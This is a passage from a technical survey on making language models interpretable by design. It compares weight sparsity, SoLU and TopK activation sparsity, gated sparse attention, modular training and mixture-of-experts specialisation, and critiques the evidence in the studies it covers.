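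The language model writes 100 candidate rules for each weight, and the best one may fit the original text by luck. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim therefore cut their text into 12 slices. They choose the rule on the first slice, check it once on another, and then score it on ten more. In the strictest test, a weight passes only if its average score over those ten slices is at least 0.75 and reliably better than that of an uninterpretable weight. They applied these tests to a sample of the nonzero weights in each model's MLP blocks:

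| Model | Same text | One new slice | Ten new slices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues' sparse model | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Drori's sparse model | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Drori's dense model | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, another dense model | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

A conference abstract, *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable*, gives higher figures of 17–35% for sparse models and 5–9% for dense ones, which match the results of the single-slice test. The stricter test lowers every figure but widens the relative gap between sparse and dense models. Drori's two models make the fairest comparison because both were trained on the same stories, and the sparse model's rate is about six times the dense model's.

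The ranking of the models is more trustworthy than their exact pass rates. When Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim had four language models write the rules, the pass rates varied by up to about 30 percentage points, but the sparse models always passed more often. The sparse models' scores also changed less from slice to slice, with about 85–90% of the variation reflecting lasting differences between weights, compared with 47% in Pythia-70m.

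Rules for when a weight matters can reveal a lot about a neuron, even though they leave out what the weight computes. One neuron in Drori's sparse model seems, from its activations alone, to detect verbs of speech. It has 86 nonzero input weights, and the researchers examined the 20 with the largest effects. Six of these matter at words such as "said" and "whispered" and raise the neuron's activation. Three matter at words such as "thought" and "believed" and lower it, which helps separate speech from thought. Others respond to punctuation or to particular words. The remaining 66 weights have effects too small to measure on the test text.

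Many of the weights that failed may be similarly unimportant, but weak effects can't fully explain the failures, since most of the weights with the largest effects failed too. Removing one weight at a time can also understate a weight's importance, because if two weights do the same job, removing either one may change little.

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim point out that zero weights need no explanation, so the great majority of a sparse model's parameters are interpretable if the zeros are counted. In the model they tested, which came from Gao and colleagues, about 99% of the weights are zero. Adding the 15% of nonzero weights that passed brings the interpretable total to roughly 99.15%. However, the nonzero weights perform all the computation, and 85% of them still have no reliable rule. Someone who wanted to change one of those weights would have no short description of where else the change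 would matter.

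## What does sparsity in activations or attention achieve?

Limiting how many units can be active, or how many other positions each position can read from, usually reduces performance less than setting most weights to zero. But each unit keeps a full set of connections, so a person may learn when a unit is active without being able to explain how it works.

### Making neurons compete

The AI company Anthropic tried an early design of this kind. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, replaced the function that each MLP block applies to its neurons. The usual function treats every neuron separately, whereas the softmax linear unit (SoLU) makes them compete:

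SoLU(x) = x × softmax(x)

Softmax, which attention also uses, turns scores into weights that sum to one. SoLU multiplies each neuron's value by its softmax weight. If four neurons have the values 4, 1, 4 and 1, their weights are about 0.48, 0.02, 0.48 and 0.02, so SoLU outputs 1.9, 0.02, 1.9 and 0.02. The large values suppress the small ones. A concept stored in one neuron, as (4, 0, 0, 0), keeps most of its strength and becomes (3.8, 0, 0, 0). A concept spread over four neurons, as (1, 1, 1, 1), drops to 0.25 in each. This makes it advantageous during training to give a concept its own neuron.

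SoLU alone made the neurons look much more interpretable, but the models performed like ordinary ones that were 30–50% smaller. Adding a layer norm after SoLU removed this performance loss. At every size up to 50 billion weights, models with both performed like ordinary models 0.95 to 1.05 times as large.

To measure legibility, the researchers looked at the passages that activated each neuron most strongly, without knowing which model it came from. They spent a minute or two on each neuron and passed it if a single idea explained at least 80% of the strongest activations. In models with up to 40 layers, about 60% of SoLU neurons passed, compared with 35% of ordinary ones. One neuron responded to text in base64, an encoding that looks like random letters and digits, and others responded to the word "die" in German, Dutch or Afrikaans, but not in English. In the largest model, which had 64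 layers, the gap was smaller, with 42% of SoLU neurons passing and 33% of ordinary ones. The researchers don't know why, but suggest that neurons in the largest model may represent concepts too sophisticated to recognise in two minutes.

The layer norm that restored the performance probably also restored some superposition. It subtracts the average of the values and divides by their standard deviation, which scales small vectors back up. Suppose a concept is spread over four neurons as (1, −1, 1, −1). SoLU shrinks it to (0.44, −0.06, 0.44, −0.06), and the layer norm turns that back into (1, −1, 1, −1). Later layers receive the concept at full strength, while a person looking at SoLU's output sees only faint activity.

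Elhage and colleagues found signs of this in a neuron that responds to "left" and "right", especially when they describe body parts. One of them sorted about a thousand examples by hand and found that weak activations were much more likely to be unrelated to those words after the layer norm than before it. They warned that SoLU may make some concepts easier to read by hiding others, which could give people a false sense that they understand everything in the layer. They later said they had become more pessimistic about their measure of legibility, because a neuron can have a single meaning when it is strongly active and several when it is not.

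Anthropic's researchers eventually gave up on using activation sparsity to make neurons legible. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) describes models in which only one neuron could be active at a time. That rules out superposition, since a concept can't be spread over several neurons, but individual neurons still responded to unrelated concepts.

Training can favour a polysemantic neuron, one that responds to several concepts, because it can give better predictions. Suppose a model has one neuron, which is either on or off, and each text contains one of four equally common concepts that lead to four different next tokens. If the neuron turns on only for the first concept, the model can assign that concept's token a probability of 1, but for the other concepts it must split its probability equally among three tokens. Its average loss is ¼ × 0 + ¾ × ln 3, or 0.82. If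 the neuron turns on for the first two concepts, the model always splits its probability between two tokens, for a loss of ln 2, or 0.69.

Bricken and colleagues concluded that changes to the architecture can't make a language model fully monosemantic. But their example depends on having fewer neurons than its four concepts. With one neuron for each concept, the loss would be zero. A model with far more neurons might therefore come closer to one meaning per neuron.

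### A wide layer with eight active neurons

The Sparse Transformer that Korznikov and colleagues built in 2026 takes this route. Its MLP blocks are very wide, and a rule called TopK sets all but the *K* largest activations to zero:

MLP output = V_out · TopK(ReLU(V_in · x))

Here x is the residual stream at one position, V_in maps it to the neurons, and V_out maps their activations back to the stream's width. If five neurons have activations of 0.9, 0, 0.4, 0.1 and 0.7 and *K* is 2, TopK leaves 0.9, 0, 0, 0 and 0.7. SoLU leaves small activations that a layer norm can scale back up, but TopK sets all but the *K* largest to exactly zero.

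The main model has five layers and a residual stream of 256 channels. Each MLP block has 32 times as many neurons as the stream has channels, or 8,192, and only eight of them can be active on a token. Korznikov and colleagues trained it on about 4.9 billion tokens of short children's stories and then scored its neurons with the description test explained earlier, in which guessing scores 0.5. They compared it with three dense models:

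| Model | Neurons per layer | Limit on active neurons | Description score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow dense model | 256 | None | 0.565 |
| Dense model with the same loss | 1,024 | None | 0.605 |
| Dense model with the same width | 8,192 | None | 0.667 |
| Sparse Transformer | 8,192 | 8 | 0.866 |

The third row shows that width alone accounts for only a small part of the gain. However, the Sparse Transformer needs eight times as many MLP neurons as the dense model whose loss it matches, which raises the number of MLP weights per layer from 0.5 million to about 4.2 million.

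The researchers also examined 20 random neurons by hand and found a specific pattern for each. One responds to loud noises, another to planning verbs such as "discuss", and a third to the lesson at the end of a story. Some of the others respond mostly to a single word, such as "who" or "Today". Heap and colleagues found that features from randomised networks also tend to respond to one or a few tokens, so neurons like the one for a story's lesson are better evidence that the model has learned something than the single-word neurons are.

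In a further experiment, the researchers trained a dense block of 1,024 neurons to imitate one of the Sparse Transformer's 8,192-neuron blocks. Without the extra width, each dense neuron ended up mixing about 150 of the sparse ones. One dense neuron combined sparse neurons that predict body parts, verbs after "they", the words "again" and "in", and expressions of time. The superposition hypothesis predicts this kind of mixing, which here appeared in a network that learned its concepts from text.

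The original block's true units are known, so it can also be used to test post-hoc methods. A sparse autoencoder tries to recover the units from the block's output, while a transcoder has to reproduce the block's output from its input. The transcoder's features matched the true units better, averaging 0.709 on a scale where 1 means a perfect match in direction, compared with 0.465 for the autoencoder's. Even with the right number of features and the right number active, neither method fully recovered the units.

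### How much width sparsity costs

Korznikov and colleagues trained 35 models in all, one for each combination of seven widths and five limits on active neurons (8, 16, 32, 64 or none). The loss on new stories roughly followed a simple law:

L = c · M^α · K^β, with c = 1.696, α = −0.038 and β = −0.015

*M* is the number of MLP neurons per residual channel, and *K* is the number of active neurons. Both exponents are negative, so the loss falls when either number rises, and *M* has the stronger effect.

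For *M* = 8, the law predicts a loss of 1.472 with 64 active neurons and 1.519 with eight. Keeping the loss at 1.472 despite this eightfold cut in active neurons requires increasing the width by a factor of 8^(0.015/0.038), or about 2.3, which raises *M* to about 18.

That figure makes sparsity look less demanding than it is, because it compares two models that are already sparse. Going from a dense model to eight active neurons took the eightfold increase in width described above. The law also can't hold indefinitely, because it sets no lower limit on the loss, and no model can predict text perfectly. Another reason is that very wide, very sparse models waste neurons. At *M* = 64 and *K* = 8, 22.9% of the neurons were dead, compared with 3.5% in the main model.

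Finding the largest activations takes time. The method in *A Faster Generalized Two-Stage Approximate Top-K* (2025) cut the time for one sparse MLP block from 89 milliseconds to 38, close to the 33 milliseconds a dense block takes.

### Circuits for single predictions

The Sparse Transformer gives "eat" a probability of 0.98 after "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to". A circuit of 11 neurons retains about 95% of that probability when all other neurons are set to zero. Removing only those 11 cuts the probability to about a fifth, whereas removing 11 random neurons barely changes it. Some neurons in the circuit respond to the last few words, others respond to the character's hunger, and those in later layers favour verbs such as "eat". Setting a hunger neuron to a strongly negative value makes "eat" much less likely and unrelated verbs such as "spin" more likely.

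Korznikov and colleagues repeated the search on 15 more prompts. In 15 of the 16 cases, 50 or fewer neurons were enough to retain 95% of the probability, and the median was 12. These circuits are much smaller than the average circuit in weight-sparse models, but the sizes can't be compared directly because each circuit here explains one prediction on one prompt, while a weight-sparse circuit has to work for a whole task.

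The small circuits also leave out backup routes. Three neurons are enough to produce "mirror" after "She brushed her hair and looked in the", but when only those three are removed, the full model still gives "mirror" a probability of about 90%. Some circuits also do better than the full model. The 20-neuron circuit for "chase" gives that word a probability of about 91%, compared with 81.5% in the full model, so it must lack neurons that favour other words. Because the circuits contain only MLP neurons, they don't show how attention carries information about Jack's hunger to the end of the sentence.

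A five-layer model trained on children's stories is good for testing interpretability methods, and it shows that a network trained on real sentences can have mostly readable neurons. Korznikov and colleagues say that abstract reasoning and knowledge of the world are beyond a model this small, so it can't show whether neurons for those would also be readable. SoLU's weaker results at 50 billion weights are a reason for caution about assuming they would be.

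The best evidence on harder text comes from *TopK Language Models* (Takahashi, Inaba and colleagues, 2025), which used a stricter design in models with up to 24 layers, trained on educational web pages. In all but the last two layers, TopK kept only the 64 largest of up to 2,048 values in the layer's output. Single units became more specific, and increasing the activation of one unit made the model write about work.

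Takahashi and colleagues' results suggest a larger cost than the modest one they describe. In the largest model, perplexity (the exponential of the loss, so lower is better) rose from 9.33 to 11.63. A dense model of the same width with only eight layers did better, at 11.22. Accuracy on ARC-Easy, a multiple-choice science test on which guessing scores about 25%, fell from 64.1% to 32.6%. These results show that good performance on children's stories is not enough to assume the Sparse Transformer would succeed on web text. They don't show that it would fail, because limiting a layer's whole output, which has to carry everything that later layers need, is probably more damaging than limiting its MLP neurons.

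### Closing most of the links between tokens

Sparse attention has worked on larger models. Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, took models that were already trained and trained them further to use fewer links between tokens. Each link, or attention edge, lets one position read from another through one head. Ordinary attention gives every available edge at least a tiny weight, so some information always gets through. The new design adds a gate to each edge:

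probability that the gate is open = σ(query · key)

edge's contribution = gate × attention weight × value

The function σ converts any number into a probability. If the product of the query and key is 2, the gate opens with probability 0.88, and if it is −6, the probability is 0.0025. The gate is 1 when open and 0 when closed, so a closed gate blocks the edge completely.

Training then minimises the expected number of open gates on the condition that the loss stays at or below a target. The method turns this condition into a single quantity:

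expected number of open gates + λ × (loss − target)

Training updates the weights to reduce this quantity and adjusts the multiplier λ automatically. λ rises when the loss is above the target, which gives better predictions more weight, and falls when the loss is below it, so more gates close. Researchers therefore don't have to decide in advance how many edges each head should keep.

Draye and colleagues applied this to GPT-2 and to OLMo-7B, an open model with 7 billion weights. They set the target loss slightly above each model's original loss, at 3.50 instead of 3.48 for GPT-2 and 2.29 instead of 2.25 for OLMo, and both models ended within 0.01 of the target. GPT-2 kept 0.22% of its attention edges and OLMo kept 0.44%. In a 64-token passage, an average GPT-2 head keeps fewer than ten of about 2,000 edges, so most positions receive nothing through it.

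OLMo also stayed close to its original scores on a range of benchmarks. The researchers trained it on passages of only 512 tokens, but in a preliminary test with a smaller model and passages of up to 8,192 tokens, the sparse and dense versions both found a hidden piece of information with about 92% accuracy.

### What sparse attention makes easier to trace

In one test, GPT-2 had to copy the next letter of a sequence it had already seen. The original model needed 61 attention heads to reproduce 90% of its preference for the right letter. The sparse model needed nine, and most of them had an easily recognised pattern in which each position reads from one earlier position a fixed distance back. Across several tasks in both models, the sparse versions needed 1.4 to 4.5 times fewer heads and 5.4 to 97 times fewer connections between components. These counts come from freezing everything outside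 the circuit, so the doubts about whether weight-sparse circuits are faithful apply here too.

The sparser attention also makes post-hoc interpretation easier. Researchers can use transcoders to find features in a dense model and calculate how strongly one feature affects another. If the two features are at different positions, attention must have carried the effect, but dozens of heads may each have carried a small part of it. In sparse GPT-2, Draye and colleagues needed 3.4 times fewer heads to account for 90% of such an effect, and the calculation took minutes instead of hours because closed gates contribute exactly nothing. For the prompt "The opposite of 'large' is", five heads carried most of the effect from "large" to the answer "small", compared with more than forty in the dense model.

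However, the extra training produces a new model, so the sparse version isn't a reliable guide to how the original GPT-2 worked. Only 40–50% of the most important heads were the same before and after the extra training. For individual edges, the overlap was 5–10%, only slightly above the 2–5% expected from randomly matched heads.

### Why it costs so little

Training the sparse version of OLMo took 14 days on a single graphics processor, which is very little computing for a model of that size, partly because the most compute-intensive step, training the original model, was already done. The method also guarantees most of the performance by design, because Draye and colleagues chose how much loss to accept and let that determine the number of edges. Gao and colleagues did the reverse, choosing how many weights to keep and accepting the resulting loss. Draye and colleagues' main finding is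 how few edges were left, which they take as a sign that much of the computation in dense attention is redundant.

The constraint probably also limits the model much less than weight sparsity does. A gate that is closed on one passage can open on the next, and every weight remains available. The MLP blocks are unchanged, with no limit on their neurons.

This flexibility also makes less of the model readable. Open gates show which positions exchange information, but the information is still a dense vector. To find out what the five heads in the "large" example were carrying, the researchers had to train transcoders, which would have taken too much compute for OLMo-7B. The Sparse Transformer, by contrast, has readable MLP neurons but ordinary attention.

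Neither design simplifies the weights. A neuron in the last layer of the Sparse Transformer can depend on any of the 32,768 neurons in the four layers before it. Only 32 of those are active at any one position, so a person can trace a single prediction, but explaining what the neuron does on every text would require accounting for all 32,768. Draye and colleagues suggest combining sparse attention with constraints on the rest of the network, such as sparse weights or a mixture of experts.

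## Do modules and experts have functions a person can name?

Even if every unit in a large network had a single meaning, a person could not learn them all. A network divided into a few dozen modules, each with its own function, would be much easier to describe, and someone who wanted to change one behaviour would know which module to examine. Researchers have trained small networks to split into such modules. They have also looked for such modules in mixture-of-experts (MoE) models, which developers adopted to save computing power.

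### Small networks that split into modules

In a brain, long connections between neurons take more energy and space than short ones. An artificial network has no such cost. If two neurons in a layer swap places and keep their weights, the network computes exactly the same thing. Liu, Gan and Tegmark (2023), in *Seeing is Believing*, conjectured that this is why artificial networks are less modular than brains. Their method, brain-inspired modular training, gives every neuron a position on a plane and minimises

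prediction error + λ × sum of (connection length × absolute value of weight)

where λ sets how heavily the connections count. Suppose the gap between two layers is 0.5. A weight of 0.8 to the neuron directly opposite costs 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4, while the same weight to a neuron 1.5 further along costs 0.8 × 2.0 = 1.6. Weights that don't help the predictions shrink towards zero, and the long ones come under the most pressure. Gradual adjustment can leave a neuron stuck far from the neurons it works with, so at intervals the method also tries swapping neurons within a layer and keeps any swap that lowers the cost.

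The resulting modules are visible in a drawing of the network. Liu and colleagues trained one network to compute both (x₁ + x₃)³ and x₂² + sin(πx₄), and it split into separate halves, one for each formula. Another network learned the distance formula √((x₁ − x₂)² + (x₃ − x₄)²). One of its layers had a single active neuron, which closely tracked the quantity under the square root. A third learned to combine reorderings of four objects. Only nine of the neurons that represented each reordering stayed active, the number the mathematics of the problem suggests.

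This legibility reduced classification accuracy only slightly. On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, accuracy fell from 98.5% to 98.0%, and it stayed at 100% on three simpler tasks. The error on formulas rose more. It went from 0.0058 to 0.0074 for the network with two halves, and increased roughly eightfold and elevenfold on two other sets of formulas, though from very low levels.

A module that is easy to see may not work on its own. Liu and colleagues trained a network to add two numbers and give the remainder after dividing by 59, and it developed three separate branches. They compare the branches to voters, but in an ordinary vote of three, two voters who agree can decide the result without the third. Removing any one branch cut the network's accuracy from 100% to between 15% and 34%. Anyone rewriting one branch would therefore have to account for the other two.

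Other researchers have penalised connections between groups of neurons without giving the neurons positions. *Clusterability in Neural Networks* (2021) reported that training this way made small networks easier to partition, with little loss of accuracy. Golechha, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *Modular Training of Neural Networks aids Interpretability*, found that the clusters in ordinary trained networks are heavily entangled. To encourage clusters that don't interact, they added a "clusterability loss" to the prediction error, and tested it on networks that classify images from MNIST and CIFAR, a set of small photographs.

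In one version of their abstract, Golechha and colleagues write that the trained networks had "different, disjoint, and smaller circuits". What appears to be a later version, which they list with the research programme MATS, still reports smaller circuits but says the clusters did not specialise more by task. If so, separating the connections didn't give each cluster its own function.

*Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules* (2025) applies the penalty on long connections to networks that learn by trial and error, and adds methods for extracting the modules automatically. *The Dual-Stream Transformer* (2026) restricts how attention heads exchange information in a language model with 29 million weights. Keeping the heads fully independent lowered performance by 8%, and allowing some mixing reduced the drop to 2.5%. It is not known whether the drops would be similar in models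 with billions of weights.

Modules can share neurons. *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest* (2026) examined ordinary language models by removing groups of directions from their activations. Removing one group affected syntax and removing another affected meaning, though the two groups shared many neurons. A person looking only at the network's wiring would miss this division.

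### How a mixture of experts works

In an MoE model, a set of smaller blocks, the experts, replaces the single MLP block in each layer. A router, which is usually just one matrix, gives every expert a score for the current token. Softmax turns the scores into weights, and only the *k* experts with the largest weights run:

routing weights g = softmax(W · x)

layer output = sum of gᵢ × Eᵢ(x) over the *k* chosen experts

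Here x is the vector from the residual stream, W is the router's matrix and Eᵢ(x) is the output of expert *i*. If four experts have scores of 2, 1, 0 and −1, their routing weights are about 0.64, 0.24, 0.09 and 0.03. With *k* = 2, the layer's output is 0.64 times the first expert's output plus 0.24 times the second's. Some models rescale the chosen weights to add up to one, which would make them 0.73 and 0.27.

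Large developers use this design because it lets a model store more without doing more computation on each token. OLMoE-1B-7B, an open model, has about 7 billion weights but uses only about 1 billion of them per token, because the router picks eight of the 64 experts in each layer. *RouterInterp* (Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde, 2026) reports that such models can use as little as 2–15% of their weights on each input. Developers usually train the router with an extra term that rewards an even spread, because it otherwise tends to send most tokens to a few experts.

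Dividing a model into experts does not make the inside of each expert easier to read. Each expert in OLMoE has 1,024 neurons, each fully connected to the residual stream. But the router records exactly which experts processed a token, so the model would be partly legible if each expert had a function that a person could name. "Mixtral of Experts", the paper on an early open MoE model, found no obvious match between experts and the topic of a text.

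### Evidence that experts are narrow specialists

In *The Expert Strikes Back*, Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026) argue that earlier researchers looked for the wrong kind of specialist. They compared six MoE models with six dense ones on 58 concepts, such as verbs, loops in code, words in capitals and fractions in the typesetting language LaTeX.

The study's main method, *k*-sparse probing, measures how many neurons it takes to recognise a concept. For each concept, the researchers picked the *k* neurons whose average activation differed most between tokens with the concept and tokens without it, then trained a simple classifier on only those neurons. If one neuron is enough, the model has a neuron for the concept, whereas a concept that needs 64 is spread out. The classifier's F1 score combines the share of its positive answers that are correct with the share of true cases it finds, and a perfect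 score is 1.

The MoE models often did nearly as well with one neuron as with many, while the dense models needed more. OLMoE clearly beat OLMo-7B, a dense model from the same family with about the same total number of weights. Models that use a smaller share of their experts also scored higher. Qwen3-30B-A3B, which uses 8 of 128, did better than Mixtral, which uses 2 of 8.

Herbst and colleagues then labelled whole experts. For each expert, they found the passages where its output, multiplied by its routing weight, was largest, and had a language model describe the expert's role in a sentence. They tested each description on ten such passages and ten that had activated other experts, much as Korznikov and colleagues did for single neurons. Most descriptions scored above 0.8.

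The descriptions mostly name small tasks. One expert in OLMoE continues chemical terms after pieces such as "amine", and another closes brackets in LaTeX. An expert in Qwen3 responds to Iran's administrative geography. Herbst and colleagues conclude that experts specialize in narrow tasks rather than broad subjects such as biology.

To test whether experts affect the output as their labels describe, researchers wrote new sentences from the labels of 30 OLMoE experts. In "We need to address the elephant in the room", the expert should act at the second "the" and make "room" more likely. In most cases, the expert was among the eight in its layer that contributed most to the expected word. This is weak evidence on its own, because only eight experts run on each token, so any expert the router picked would be among them. On sentences written for other experts, the router left the expert out 80%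 of the time, but choosing 8 of the 64 experts at random would leave it out 87.5% of the time. The useful evidence is that the router picked experts more often on their own sentences than on sentences written for others.

### The advantage of having more experts to choose from

For each concept, Herbst and colleagues reported the score of the best component in the whole model. OLMoE has 1,024 experts across its 16 layers, while OLMo-7B has 32 MLP blocks, so OLMoE had many more chances to get a high score by luck.

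The researchers also tested each expert on fewer tokens. Each concept had 5,000 tokens, but an expert was tested only on those the router sent to it. An OLMoE expert would receive about 625 on average, and a quarter of those, about 156, would be in the test set. With so few tokens, the measured score of an expert whose true score is 0.80 would typically be off by about 0.03 by chance. If every expert had that true score, the best of 1,024 would score roughly 0.90. The best of 32 dense blocks with the same true score, each tested on 1,250 tokens, would score only about 0.82. These estimates assume that the researchers used the same test tokens to choose the best component and to score it, which seems likely because they describe only a training set and a test set.

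Filtering the tokens can also make the test easier. The researchers balanced the examples of each concept before filtering, but a router that reacts to the concept would undo the balance. If 90% of the tokens that reached an expert had the concept, a classifier that always predicted the concept would score 0.95 without using any neuron.

Picking the best of many experts favours the MoE models, though it's hard to say by how much. It may also explain some of the trend towards cleaner neurons in sparser models, because Qwen3 has 6,144 experts to choose from and Mixtral has only 256. A fairer comparison would choose the expert on one set of tokens and score it on another, keep the concept equally common in both, and give the dense model as many tries. Herbst and colleagues cite experiments on toy models in which sparser routing reduced superposition, so their conclusion isn't implausible, but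 their own comparison is weaker evidence for it than the near-perfect scores make it seem.

### Routing that doesn't follow the subject

Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick (2026), in *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs*, start from the fact that the router is a matrix. If two tokens have similar vectors x₁ and x₂, their scores have to be similar too:

‖W·x₁ − W·x₂‖ ≤ ‖W‖ × ‖x₁ − x₂‖

where ‖W‖ is the most that the matrix can stretch any vector. They prove a tighter version of this bound and confirm the pattern in five models. The reverse doesn't hold, because a router with a few dozen scores ignores many of the differences between vectors with thousands of numbers. Two quite different tokens can therefore go to the same experts. On this view, an expert's specialisation comes from how the model arranges its internal vectors, and explaining the experts is at least as hard as explaining those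 vectors.

They also tested whether a person could predict the routing from the subject of a text. They ran three MoE models on solutions that 60 models had written to 30 questions from a mathematics contest. For each solution, they listed the most-used experts that together handled 80% of the routing, then compared pairs of lists with the overlap measure described earlier for circuits.

Routing overlapped by about 60% for solutions to the same question written by different models, roughly the same as for solutions to different questions written by one model. It overlapped much more for two solutions to the same question written by the same model. The routing therefore depended about as much on which model wrote the solution as on which problem it solved.

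This rules out the idea that each expert handles one kind of mathematical problem, but it is compatible with the specialists that Herbst and colleagues describe. An expert that closes LaTeX brackets would be active in any solution with a lot of LaTeX, whatever the problem, and models differ in how they format their work.

A model can also use different experts when reading a prompt than when answering it. In the later layers of gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, a difficult exam question and an encyclopedia passage about Wimbledon used almost the same experts, but the routing changed once the model started to answer the question. When the researchers kept only 12 of the 32 experts in each of the last two layers, the loss on prompts rose by less than 10%, but the loss on the model's answers rose substantially. Testing on prompts alone would therefore have made the other 20 experts in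 each layer seem nearly useless.

In *The Illusion of Specialization*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) found that the same few experts in each layer received a large share of the routing weight in nearly every subject area. They grouped the 57 subjects of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, into nine areas such as mathematics, law and biology. Each layer's "standing committee" had about two to five experts. In a deep layer of DeepSeek-V2-Lite, four of the 64 routed experts received 70.5% of the weight. The committees often handled words such as "the" and "which", while technical terms went to many different experts.

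By default, the researchers recorded the routing only at the last token of each prompt. Multiple-choice prompts tend to end the same way whatever the subject, so some of the agreement in routing between law and biology may come from identical endings. Suppressing the committee in a single layer cut the model's correct answers from 39% to between 3% and 12%. This shows that the layer depends on those experts, but removing any experts with that much routing weight might do the same damage. The researchers acknowledge that they didn't compare this with the effect of removing other experts.

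### One expert, many unrelated jobs

Lasy and colleagues offer a different explanation for why experts are hard to name. Language has far more narrow topics and patterns, which they call micro-domains, than a layer has experts, so each expert must handle several. They propose that these are mostly unrelated, much as unrelated concepts share a neuron in superposition. One expert, for example, responded to both "C/C++ preprocessor directives" and "spices and herbs".

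Researchers give two reasons to expect a single expert to handle unrelated topics. Topics that rarely appear together interfere little when they share an expert, as with features in superposition. The training term that rewards an even spread of tokens across experts may also contribute. If a batch covers only a few subjects, spreading its tokens evenly means dividing each subject among many experts.

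One test of whether each expert covers a single subject used sparse autoencoders to find the 20 features that best predicted when the router would choose each expert, then sorted features into about 50 groups by meaning. If every expert covered one subject, its 20 features should fall into one group. In the deepest layers tested, they fell into an average of 10.8 groups in OLMoE and 11.3 in gpt-oss-20b. Random features would have fallen into about 16.6, so the experts do have some themes, but not one each. Requiring a single group is strict, since a subject as broad as medicine could easily cover several, but both averages are much closer to the random figure than to one.

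Lasy and colleagues then wrote descriptions that list the patterns for each expert, using up to 45 features, and compared them with descriptions written by the method of Herbst and colleagues. A language model had to use the description to judge whether the router had sent any of the marked tokens in a passage to the expert. Only 15% of the passages were positive:

| Description of the expert | gpt-oss-20b | OLMoE |
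|---|---|---|
| List of the 100 tokens most often sent to it | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| One-sentence label, as in Herbst and colleagues | 0.38 | 0.31 |
| Summary of many features, as in Lasy and colleagues | 0.49 | 0.60 |

The one-sentence labels scored much lower than in the original study, where most scored above 0.8. Part of the drop comes from differences between the tests. Always answering yes scores 0.67 when half the passages are positive but only 0.26 when 15% are. The original test also used the passages where the expert had its largest effect, while the new one included ordinary passages. For 19% of OLMoE's experts, the label was so narrow that it scored zero. A short label can accurately describe the passages where an expert has its largest effect and still miss most of what the expert does.

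The longer descriptions are better, but they are closer to an index than a name. Even these leave many routing decisions unexplained.

### Following each expert's contribution

Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SAE Interprets MoE*, measured what experts contribute, which can differ from how often the router picks them. They trained a sparse autoencoder with about a million features on the output of a layer in Qwen3. Because that output is a weighted sum, the activation of each feature divides exactly into one part per expert, plus a constant:

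feature's activation = sum of gᵢ × (feature's weights · expert *i*'s output) + constant

In layer 30, the expert with the highest routing weight received 23% of the total weight on average, but the largest contributor to a feature supplied 51% of the experts' positive contributions. About 62% of the layer's features had exactly one dominant expert, meaning one with an average share of at least 20%, so the experts divide the work more clearly than the routing weights would lead one to expect.

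Some of the experts are easy to name. For one expert, 86.7% of the sampled features it dominates concern Java programming, compared with 1.9% of features from the other experts. Others specialise in web pages (78.6%) or geometry (78.1%). But these are hand-picked examples, and another expert in the same layer covers both algorithms and physical fitness, the kind of mixture that Lasy and colleagues describe. Zhuo and colleagues studied three layers of one model and labelled the experts in only one layer.

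### Where the studies disagree

The five studies seem to contradict one another partly because they measured different things:

| Study | What the researchers measured | Text they used |
|---|---|---|
| Herbst and colleagues | Neurons inside the best expert, and the expert's largest outputs | Tokens that the router sent to the expert |
| Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick | Which experts the router used most | Mainly prompts and full solutions |
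| Wang, Xu and colleagues | Routing weight | Mainly the last token of exam questions |
| Lasy and colleagues | When the router chose the expert | General text, with and without the expert |
| Zhuo and colleagues | The expert's share of each feature | 1.5 billion tokens of general text |

An expert can cover unrelated topics even if each of its neurons responds to only one. For example, an expert for C++ and spices could have one neuron for each, and the two would not interfere with each other because the topics rarely occur together. Herbst and colleagues may therefore be right about the neurons even if their labels for whole experts are too simple.

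The disagreement about the labels is harder to resolve. Both teams studied OLMoE. Herbst and colleagues say that one sentence can usually describe what an expert does, while Lasy and colleagues find that such a sentence predicts the routing worse than a list of tokens does. The test on ordinary text matters more to anyone who wants to change an expert, because the change would affect everything the expert does.

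Two studies of Qwen3 also seem to disagree about how much the model relies on a few experts. Wang, Xu and colleagues found that three of its 128 experts received 51% of the routing weight in a deep layer. In the deepest layer that Zhuo and colleagues examined, every expert dominated some features, and the top ten accounted for 30% of all links between experts and features. Measuring at the last token could explain the difference, but nobody has tested both methods on the same text.

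An expert can be a useful target for intervention even if it has more than one function. Lasy and colleagues cite work in which switching off a small set of experts reliably changed whether a model refused unsafe requests, and other work in which a model kept most of its coding ability after losing half its experts. These results show that certain experts contribute to a behaviour, but those experts may also do other things. Zhuo and colleagues predict that editing an expert would mainly affect the features it dominates, but they haven't tested this.

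### Designs meant to make experts legible

If experts mix subjects because a model has too few experts, adding more should reduce the mixing. Dividing 10,000 micro-domains among 128 experts gives each about 78, while 10,000 experts could have one each. Monet, a 2025 design by Park and colleagues, uses far more experts than ordinary models. According to Lasy and colleagues, Monet shows that routing becomes easier to interpret as the number of experts grows.

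*Mixture of Experts Made Intrinsically Interpretable* (2025) introduced MoE-X, which also changes the router. An ordinary router learns to choose experts for each token in whatever way improves predictions, while the MoE-X router favors experts whose activations are easier to interpret. This is meant to reduce polysemanticity during training, so that the model doesn't need extensive post-hoc analysis.

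Lasy and colleagues describe routing in MoE-X as only somewhat interpretable and note that it takes more experts than is optimal for a given amount of computing power. Most MoE models have between 8 and 128 experts per layer. A developer who went well beyond the optimum would probably get a less capable model for the same money.

Another option is to keep the usual number of experts and name combinations of them. OLMoE's router can choose eight experts from 64 in about 4.4 billion ways, so a combination could be specific to one topic even if none of its members is. Lasy and colleagues suggest studying these combinations, or the path a token takes from layer to layer. A person would still need to group the combinations, since nobody could name billions of them one at a time.

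## Are Kolmogorov–Arnold networks readable, and do they keep up?

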